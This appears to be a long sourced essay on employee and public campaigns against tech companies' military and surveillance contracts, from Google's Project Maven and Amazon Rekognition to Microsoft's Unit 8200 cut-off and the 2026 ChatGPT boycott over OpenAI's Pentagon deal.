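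Maven also seemed likely to help Google win other work. Black described it as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, and called the military's fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless". Laura Nolan thought executives were really after JEDI. Google therefore gave up little money immediately but a good deal of possible business later. The contract was due to expire in nine months, so managers could concede by letting it lapse, which was easier than breaking it and avoided a dispute with the Pentagon. The small immediate loss and the easy exit both fit Jane McAlevey's view that workers need less power to win a concession when the employer gives up less.

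Recruitment may have mattered too, as Belfield's account of scarce AI talent would predict. One of the employees who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer "in good faith recommend anyone join Google", and many of the academics who signed the letter taught students Google wanted to hire. This is an inference, though, because none of the executives' published remarks mention trouble with hiring. A dozen resignations were too few to slow the company down, but they could have worried managers, mainly as a sign that more people might leave.

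### Who took over the work

Google did the agreed work until the contract ended. In an email to staff in early 2019, Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, confirmed that it would not renew. He said an unnamed technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, but not its AI services. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement, according to The Intercept (2019). Google had stopped building the image recognition software but could still earn money by renting computers to the firm that replaced it, which was less than the employees had asked for.

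In December 2019, AI News (2019), citing Business Insider, reported that the data analysis company Palantir had taken up the project. It is not clear whether Palantir was the company in Walker's email. Other suppliers had been available all along. Amazon had competed for the original contract, according to the leaked emails, and its cloud division already had some Maven work.

The protest did not visibly slow the programme. The Pentagon allocated an extra $100 million to Maven a month after Google's role became public, and the project's budget for fiscal 2020 was $221 million. In 2026 the journalist Katrina Manson, author of a book about Maven, told Tech Policy Press that the United States was using it in combat on a larger scale than ever before.

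Maven also became more secretive. According to Lawfare, an exemption that began not long after the controversy at Google has for years prevented reporters from obtaining Maven's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The timing suggests that officials wanted to avoid similar publicity, although they may also have had ordinary security reasons.

### The JEDI withdrawal

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, saying that it could not be sure the work would comply with its AI Principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have.

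If the first reason was sincere, the Maven protest led Google to give up a chance at a contract hundreds of times larger than the Maven contract. The second reason was certainly real. Conger and Cameron had noted in March that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services designed for secret information and that Google had no similar product. If Google expected to lose anyway, it could present its withdrawal as a matter of principle. The Principles probably made it easier to withdraw, but JEDI is weak evidence that they stopped Google from taking work it could have won.

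Google later took a renewed interest in Pentagon cloud computing, according to a Gizmodo report on protests against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### How organising became harder

Laura Nolan told Fortune that Google also "very much started to crack down on internal communication" by closing many mailing lists and its internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Employees had learned about Maven from a mailing list, and they had gathered thousands of signatures inside the company before most outsiders knew of the letter. Without such forums, workers who object to a contract have more trouble finding others who do.

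She was a critic who had left in 2018, so she did not see most of these changes from inside. Ariel Koren, an employee who protested against Nimbus, described the same shift to Gizmodo, from fairly open communication before Maven to secrecy after it. In August 2019 Google issued guidelines that discouraged political arguments at work, which is consistent with both accounts.

That November Google dismissed four employees who had been active in workplace protests. Google said they had broken its data security rules, but the employees said it was retaliating against them for organising. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped lead the opposition to Maven, had already left in July. According to SiliconANGLE (2019), she had complained that Google told her to "abandon her work on AI ethics" after she helped organise a later staff walkout. These disputes involved several campaigns, so they can't all be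 counted as punishment for Maven, but they gave employees reason to think that organising had become riskier.

Laura Nolan also blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, which she said had weakened staff across the industry. She added that tech workers had never been well organised because employers had usually treated them well. If she is right, Google's staff would have lost some leverage even if the company had left every mailing list open.

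### The end of the pledge

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in developing AI. They said that companies and governments sharing their values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security", as Fortune (2025) reported. Google (2026) says the revised Principles still guide its work.

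In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and in 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The company "now embraces national security work", according to an extract from Manson's book published in Breaking Defense (2026).

### A concession or a delay

Google's decision meets the definition of a concession, and the company kept its central promise. It stopped developing Maven's image recognition when the contract ended and left the pledge in place for more than six and a half years. Beatrice Nolan writes that the episode made Google wary of any project for the American defence industry. Few of the boycott victories in King's studies have as much evidence that the company did what it said.

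The pledge's effect on Google in those years is less certain. It was narrow, Google's own staff judged whether projects complied, and outsiders rarely saw the projects that staff turned down. The pledge may have kept Google out of several weapons contracts, or it may mostly have ruled out work the company didn't want anyway.

For people who wanted the military to stop using AI to find targets, the protest achieved very little. Belfield's idea of staff as veto players helps explain why. Google's employees could veto Google's participation, but not Palantir's or Amazon's. The protest may not even have delayed the military's work, since there is no good evidence that the Pentagon had to wait for a replacement.

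The employees' letter, however, asked Google to leave the business of war, not the Pentagon to end Maven. By that standard, they won part of what they asked for. Google's pledge lasted for years, but employees could not enforce it because it was a company policy that Google could change without the consent of its staff or anyone else.

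## Cloud and facial recognition contracts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

In June 2018, weeks after Google told its staff that it would let the Project Maven contract lapse, employees at Amazon and Microsoft asked their companies to stop selling technology to police forces and immigration agencies. Both companies refused. Staff and campaigners have since made similar demands about the US Army and the Israeli military, and have usually been refused. But Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to American police in 2020, and in 2025 Microsoft cut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit.

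### The letters Microsoft turned down

Microsoft had a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports migrants, and had written in a blog post that its cloud could help ICE with facial recognition. In the spring of 2018 the Trump administration began separating children from their parents at the Mexican border. More than 100 employees then signed an open letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, called the separations "cruel and abusive", but said Microsoft supplied ICE only with email, calendars and document management. Trump ended the policy that week after a national outcry, and Microsoft kept the contract.

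In February 2019 Microsoft employees objected to a $479 million contract to adapt the HoloLens for soldiers in combat. The HoloLens is a headset that overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. The employees wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and set up an independent ethics board. They argued that they had not signed up to build weapons and should have a say in how the company used their work, one of the three grounds Nedzhvetskaya and Tan identified. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. In 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a follow-on contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years.

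The defence company Anduril took over the headset project from Microsoft in 2025, after years of delays and complaints from soldiers that the device made them feel sick. The handover came six years after the employees' letter, and Microsoft had received a much larger contract in between, so it is hard to credit the employees with the change.

Each letter drew a few hundred signatures at most, compared with about 4,000 for the Maven petition, and the Army contract was worth far more than Google's share of Maven. The signatories also objected to the work ICE and the Army do, and didn't allege that either had broken Microsoft's rules. To agree with them, Microsoft would have had to declare part of the US government an unfit customer.

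### Amazon Rekognition

Police can use Rekognition, Amazon's software for analysing faces and other images, to compare a suspect's photograph with a database of mugshots. The American Civil Liberties Union revealed in 2018 that Amazon was selling it to police forces, then led a coalition against the sales (ACLU, 2020). That June, Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, demanding that the company end the sales and stop providing computing power to Palantir, which worked for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. An anonymous employee said in October that 450 people had signed the letter. Amazon kept selling the software, and Bezos said that month that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department.

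In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. It wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and that police should set it much higher. In 2019 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that Rekognition misjudged the gender of roughly 31% of the darker-skinned women in their test and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected, correctly, that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a database, but that gave little reason to assume that matching was free of the same problem.

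The audits led companies to improve their products. IBM's and Microsoft's software made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women in the 2019 audit than when Buolamwini had tested it a year earlier. But evidence of a fault tends to lead companies to fix the fault, which doesn't address the objection that police shouldn't have facial recognition at all.

Amazon's shareholders did not force it to change its policy either. In 2019, a shareholder proposal to halt Rekognition sales to governments won about 2% of the vote, and one asking for an independent study won about 27%. Shareholders rejected several more proposals about Rekognition and surveillance on 27 May 2020, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

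Two days before that vote, a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, and protests were spreading across the country. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. The same day, Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill that would have limited federal officers' use of the technology and banned it on body cameras, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre notes. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell facial recognition to police until there was a national law.

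Pisani (2020) reported in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that Amazon did not say why it acted when it did. In its short statement, though, the company said that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge" and might use the year to write rules. Amazon had been calling for regulation for some time, and a federal law might have suited it better than the bans that San Francisco and other cities had begun to pass.

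The timing of Amazon's halt on police use of Rekognition suggests that the protests and IBM's withdrawal prompted it. The staff letter was two years old by then, and the error rates had not changed that week. IBM's decision made it harder for Amazon to stay silent and reduced the risk that a rival would take the business. But the earlier campaign probably determined what Amazon gave up. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* stresses the years of pressure from civil society groups and investors. Without that pressure, few protesters in 2020 would have connected police violence with a cloud computing company.

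Selling facial recognition to police brought in little money. The Washington Post found in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's first police customers, was paying about $7 a month for its searches. This fits Jane McAlevey's rule that winning a concession takes less power when it costs the employer little.

Congress passed no such law within the year. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021). The extension is better evidence of a lasting change than the original announcement, because the protests had subsided and Amazon could have let the moratorium expire. Resuming sales would presumably have revived the campaign and brought in very little money.

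But the moratorium is narrower than the demand. It applies to police departments that use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and Amazon exempted groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims from the start. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project to use Rekognition to find things like weapons and nudity in images, which doesn't require comparing faces. The moratorium also doesn't cover foreign armies, a gap that became important in 2026.

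### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won a joint $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. That October, about 90 Google and 300 Amazon employees, writing anonymously in the Guardian, called on both companies to pull out. The campaign became known as No Tech for Apartheid. MPower Change and Jewish Voice for Peace, two groups that campaign for Palestinian rights, backed it.

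In OPB's *Google worker says the company is 'silencing our voices'* (2024), a dismissed Google employee said the group had spoken at Google's company meetings, taken its concerns to management and set up tables with fliers. On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 protesters went to Google offices in New York, Seattle and Silicon Valley. Some stayed for nearly ten hours, and police arrested nine. Google dismissed 28 employees within two days, Alba and Love (2024) reported. Later that month, staff complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, that Google had fired about 50 people or put them on leave, according to KXLF.

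Google said it had confirmed that everyone it fired was "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings" (Legal Dive). Nine of them later filed a class action alleging retaliation (Courthouse News). Google kept the contract. In June 2026, graduating students walked out of a speech by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over the company's business with Israel (Israelnetz, *Google und Israel*, 2026).

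Comparing Nimbus with Maven shows some of the reasons for the failure. Nimbus was worth more than a hundred times the $9 million that Google said Maven was worth, it had years left to run, and far fewer people protested. Google also denied the central accusation, saying that the contract was not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. Days before the sit-ins, Time magazine had reported that Israel's Ministry of Defense was a Google Cloud customer. The report embarrassed Google, but being a customer doesn't break any rule.

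The contract may have been another obstacle. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids Google and Amazon to suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if a ministry or military unit breaks their terms of service. Google has said that the ministries agree to follow its acceptable use policy, but it can do little to enforce that policy if it cannot cut them off. Abdalla argues that companies now write contracts to withstand staff pressure. This contract is similar, although the customer apparently insisted on the terms.

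### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and lost, partly because it would not accept some of Israel's conditions, according to the same Guardian report. It still had a large separate business with the Israeli military. In 2024, a group of current and former employees called No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud platform, began campaigning against this business. That October, Microsoft fired two members hours after they organised an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*).

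In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's products after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that it was using Azure to compile information from mass surveillance. Microsoft reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm. That May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

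On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published much more specific evidence that Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people at the company and in Israeli intelligence. According to the documents, servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza.

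Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. It examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the military's files, which Microsoft regards as private. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that the investigators had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", and he thanked the Guardian.

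Microsoft's decision was the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military during the war, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*. The military kept its other Microsoft services. Hossam Nasr, a No Azure for Apartheid organiser whom Microsoft had fired, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but complained that it affected only one unit.

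The effect on the surveillance itself seems to have been small. Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and Davies and Abraham's intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, quotes an Israeli official as saying there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. An official would probably say so anyway, but the claim is believable because the military had a copy of the data. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the same work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

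### Who moved Microsoft

The protests at Microsoft grew much more confrontational in the weeks between the Guardian's article and the decision. Demonstrators camped at the headquarters in Redmond and protested in kayaks outside executives' waterfront homes. Seven people barricaded themselves in Smith's office. Police made 25 arrests in eight days, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest*. Microsoft fired four employees, two of them for the sit-in, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. About a month after the sit-in, Microsoft did part of what the protesters had asked.

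Nasr sees this as proof that "direct action works, that escalation works" (quoted in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026). *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis from the British business and human rights institute IHRB, attributes the decision to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than to staff criticism or whistleblowing.

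Microsoft opened the second review before the encampment began, so the encampment can't have caused it. That supports the institute on one point. The sit-in could still have made executives more anxious to show a result. A year of quieter protest also came before the review, including an engineer's interruption of Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May. In July, 60 investors asked Microsoft to examine how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. They held $80 million of shares in a company worth more than $3 trillion.

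The institute's claim about whistleblowing is less convincing. The Guardian's article relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents, and some of its sources worked at the company. As with Maven, journalists made the story public but depended on insiders. Those insiders may have mattered more than the employees who held a sit-in at Smith's office.

European law added to the pressure on Microsoft. The recordings were stored in the Netherlands, and the institute says that the possible breach of European Union law alarmed the company. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, according to documents that +972 Magazine describes. Microsoft's lawyers might well have wanted the data removed even if no employee had protested, though they would have had less reason to look for it.

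### Why a broken rule made a difference

Microsoft refused general moral demands in 2018 and 2019, and later refused No Azure for Apartheid's main demand, that it end all business with the Israeli military. It acted when someone published evidence that a particular customer was breaking terms the customer had already accepted. This evidence made it easier to act because Microsoft could suspend the service without breaching the contract itself. Microsoft could also say it was enforcing a principle it applied everywhere, so it didn't have to take a side in the war or seem to reward people it had just fired. Because the breach concerned particular subscriptions, it could switch those off and keep the rest of the contract. Doing nothing would also have been risky once the evidence was public.

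But the terms were already in force in May 2025, when Microsoft found no violation, even though the Associated Press had reported mass surveillance data on Azure and linked several subscriptions to Unit 8200. The August article added the quantity of data and the country where the servers were, which investigators could check against Microsoft's records. Microsoft also had some freedom in interpreting its rules. In May it summarised them as forbidding customers to inflict harm or affect people in unlawful ways. It did not say until August that they ruled out this kind of surveillance.

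Accounts differ on how much Microsoft's leaders already knew about the surveillance. The institute believes that staff in Israel concealed facts from headquarters, so that the first review cleared the company "partly because those who knew most told the least". If so, the Guardian's reporting gave executives new information. But Nadella had met Unit 8200's commander in 2021 and, according to the leaked documents, called the partnership critical. Microsoft says that he attended the meeting for ten minutes and that the company knew nothing of the surveillance. If senior people did know, publicity changed their minds and the broken rule was mainly a convenient justification.

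Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police even though they had broken no rule. They were using the software for the purpose Amazon had sold it for. They sometimes ignored Amazon's advice about confidence thresholds, but that advice was not binding. Amazon was under exceptional public pressure, a competitor had acted first, and the revenue was trivial. So a company can make a concession without a breach, but a breach lets it make one in more ordinary circumstances, and when the customer is as valuable as Unit 8200 was to Microsoft, which had expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

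Governments can respond by using contracts to remove the company's right to enforce its rules, as Israel reportedly did with Nimbus. Large customers could also demand contracts like Israel's. Berger (2025) suggests in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that security agencies may avoid relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs like Microsoft's become common.

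### What happened in 2026

In May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend any business tied to serious abuses. Around then the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary and other senior staff left, and Microsoft put its French management in charge of the subsidiary. Microsoft closed the inquiry in June. The findings had not changed since September, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, and the company still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI. The Decoder points out that nobody examined the stored data, and that Microsoft's report leaves out the departures in Israel.

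Microsoft promised to review national security contracts more carefully before signing them and to oversee staff who hold foreign security clearances. It has also opened a channel for employees to report, anonymously if they wish, uses of its technology that they think violate company policy. The channel suits the kind of complaint that succeeded in 2025, but not an engineer's objection to selling to an army at all, since such a sale would not in itself violate the policy.

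In November 2026 the Guardian published documents about Amazon. The Israeli military had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026), a summary in Turkish. The military used Amazon's own facial recognition technology and had told the company about it, according to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon για να παρακολουθεί* (2026), in Greek. Amazon had stopped letting American police compare faces with Rekognition six years earlier, but a foreign army was now reportedly using its technology for much the same purpose on a whole population.

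Amazon now faces evidence about as specific as the evidence Microsoft faced in August 2025, but it is in a weaker position to act and perhaps less willing. If the army's work falls under Nimbus, Amazon may have no right to cut it off. If the army did tell Amazon about the project, Amazon can't say, as Microsoft did, that it was unaware of the surveillance. Amazon also did not acknowledge an earlier request from EFF to be open about its work.

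## OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the ChatGPT boycott of 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks. Three days later, after many users had deleted ChatGPT and some OpenAI staff had publicly questioned the deal, the company announced stricter terms on surveillance. Google had taken about three months to give up Project Maven, and Microsoft had taken seven weeks after the Guardian's article to cut off Unit 8200. OpenAI moved much faster, but it kept the contract and changed its wording, and the public has seen only extracts.

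### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to prototype military AI tools. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude under a policy with two firm *use restrictions*, or bans on certain uses. The policy prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

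That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept *any lawful use*, contract language that lets a government customer use a model for whatever the law allows. In January 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include that language in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that AI allowed things "existing law was not written to address". If that is right, a promise to obey the law does not rule out mass surveillance. Critics soon raised the same problem with OpenAI's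 contract.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do business with the company.

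In August the California court ruled that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism, and the government said it would appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court was pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

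### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own contract hours after both Trump's order and a meeting with all its staff, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). Earlier that day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic for standing firm (Fortune, 2026). Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, and the company added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

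The Pentagon could accept these limits from OpenAI because they differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even where the law allowed them, whereas the clauses OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) let the military use the system for "all lawful purposes" and listed laws and policies the military already had to follow.

Besides those clauses, OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, that it would operate its own safety filters, and that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater", but Anthropic had fewer of them. The court found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its restrictions technically, whereas OpenAI says its filters let it check for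 itself that the military respects its limits.

### How QuitGPT counted its supporters

The ChatGPT boycott began before the Pentagon contract. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. A loose group of activists responded with a campaign called QuitGPT. About 17,000 people had signed its pledge when TechRadar published *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

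The boycott numbers became much larger after the Pentagon deal. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) gave a figure of 1.5 million people on 1 March, and within days the campaign claimed 2.5 million. According to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that total covered people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. Someone who shared a post and kept using ChatGPT would count, so the figure is better described as 2.5 million actions than as 2.5 million lost users, although several headlines reported it as the number of people who had left.

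In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, the organisers later claimed 4.5 million supporters and more than 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. Psst.org did not verify the figures. The organisers also said they had cut OpenAI's market capitalisation by $1.5 billion, which is hard to interpret because its shares were not publicly traded.

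### What the app data show

Sensor Tower, a research firm independent of the campaign, estimates that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, a rise of 295% (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). The organisers told Psst.org that the rise was almost 600%. Over the first four days, uninstalls were about three times the previous month's average, so the rise lasted more than a day.

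But few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so a percentage rise in uninstalls doesn't show how many people left. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday, but some of that may have been a normal weekend dip, and the number was only 2% lower than the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

Claude gained much more relative to its size. It reached first place in Apple's US app store on 28 February, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger.

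Data on the following months are mixed. Uninstalls of ChatGPT were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Some of that growth would have happened without a boycott, since the app had more users than in 2025. Claude's share of the traffic that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, to 2.91%, then slipped to 2.66% in April, TechRadar reported, citing the web analytics firm Statcounter.

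By mid-2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users and Claude had 245 million, according to Sensor Tower figures in The American Bazaar. ChatGPT's market share had fallen below half for the first time since its launch, but Google's Gemini, which had no part in the February dispute, had 662 million users and was also taking customers from ChatGPT.

None of these figures track individual boycotters, so they can't show how many returned to ChatGPT. The closest evidence is about chatbot users in general. Blacker (2026) reports that about a quarter of people who have stopped using AI start again in any given month, mostly as occasional users. That figure excludes boycotters who switched to Claude, because they never stopped using AI.

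### What the boycott could have cost

OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users, so 2.5 million actions came to about 0.3% of them even if every action was a different person leaving. Most users pay nothing. Suppose that a tenth of the actions were cancellations by people who paid $20 a month and stayed away for a year:

250,000 subscribers × $20 × 12 months = $60 million

The organisers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations would mean a loss of $48 million. The loss in the first case would be 0.3% of revenue for a company taking in $20 billion a year, and OpenAI's 2026 revenue is probably higher. If only one action in a hundred was a paid cancellation, the loss would be $6 million.

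A $60 million loss looks bigger next to the Pentagon deal. The 2025 agreement that OpenAI and the Pentagon were expanding was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. On these assumptions, the boycott could have cost OpenAI more than half of what the contract brought in, though the company presumably also hoped for larger military contracts later. Shopifreaks notes that OpenAI had recently missed internal targets for revenue and users, which may have made executives more nervous about a small loss.

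### Staff at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's leaders were considering their employees' views before these events. In early February, the company agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, where the Pentagon was also asking for "all lawful uses". According to Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, the company had deliberated for months over whether staff would accept the deployment.

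During the dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google signed a joint letter, known as Not Divided after its website, urging both companies to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. Townhall put the number of signatures at almost 500, far fewer than the about 4,000 on the Maven petition. A letter across rival companies is a sensible way to stop one company from taking over work that another gives up, as happened with Maven, if the companies listen, but OpenAI signed its contract anyway.

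On 13 March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case) in the Washington appeals court. The brief supported Anthropic, a competitor of both employers. OpenAI had announced its amendment eleven days earlier, so the brief can't have contributed to it. QuitGPT's organisers also mention "some big employee resignations" since their launch, but give no names and don't say that the contract was the reason.

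### The contract before and after

On Monday 2 March, Altman told staff that OpenAI was amending the contract, then posted the message publicly. OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the language but not yet formally signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). The amendment added new clauses and left the original ones in place.

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Terms announced on 2 and 3 March |
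|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing surveillance law | Adds that nobody shall "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Personal data on sale | No mention | Adds that the Pentagon understands the ban to cover commercially acquired data |
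| Military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | No exclusion | The Pentagon "affirmed" that they will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| High-stakes decisions | The system may not take over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | No change |
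| Domestic policing | Only as the law on military involvement in policing permits | No change |

The addition about personal data matters most. American data brokers sell location histories, browsing records and financial details. Axios pointed out that the original wording named only "private information", so the military could still have bought this data. A model that can read millions of purchased records makes them far more useful for surveillance, and Amodei had raised much the same concern.

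The exclusion of intelligence agencies is weaker than it looks. On its page, OpenAI quotes two new clauses, neither of which mentions the NSA, and reports only that the Pentagon affirmed the exclusion. Altman did say, however, that serving those agencies would require a change to the contract.

OpenAI conceded nothing on weapons. It publicly rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI says the gap doesn't matter because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, and the contract covers only the cloud. The cloud-only limit is a real obstacle, but a later agreement could change how OpenAI delivers the model.

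### Whether anyone could enforce it

Observers disagreed about how a court would read the new surveillance clauses. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could explain why the ban exists or could limit it. If it limits the ban, any surveillance the law permits would still be allowed. Because the clauses use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", the ban may also not cover a programme that targets foreigners but collects Americans' data along the way. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought the update addressed the questions the first version had left open. But he added, in a statement quoted by TechRadar, that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

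OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed, so that later changes can't loosen the limits. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons but not for "law, regulation, or Department policy" in general, so OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about which version applies.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. To do so, it would first have to discover the breach on a classified network, and then risk the kind of punishment that Anthropic had just received for insisting on its limits.

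In September two articles based on a lawsuit for government records added to the doubts. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. On 6 February both sides had signed a separate paper recording OpenAI's agreement to a contract version with the same number as the one The Intercept described.

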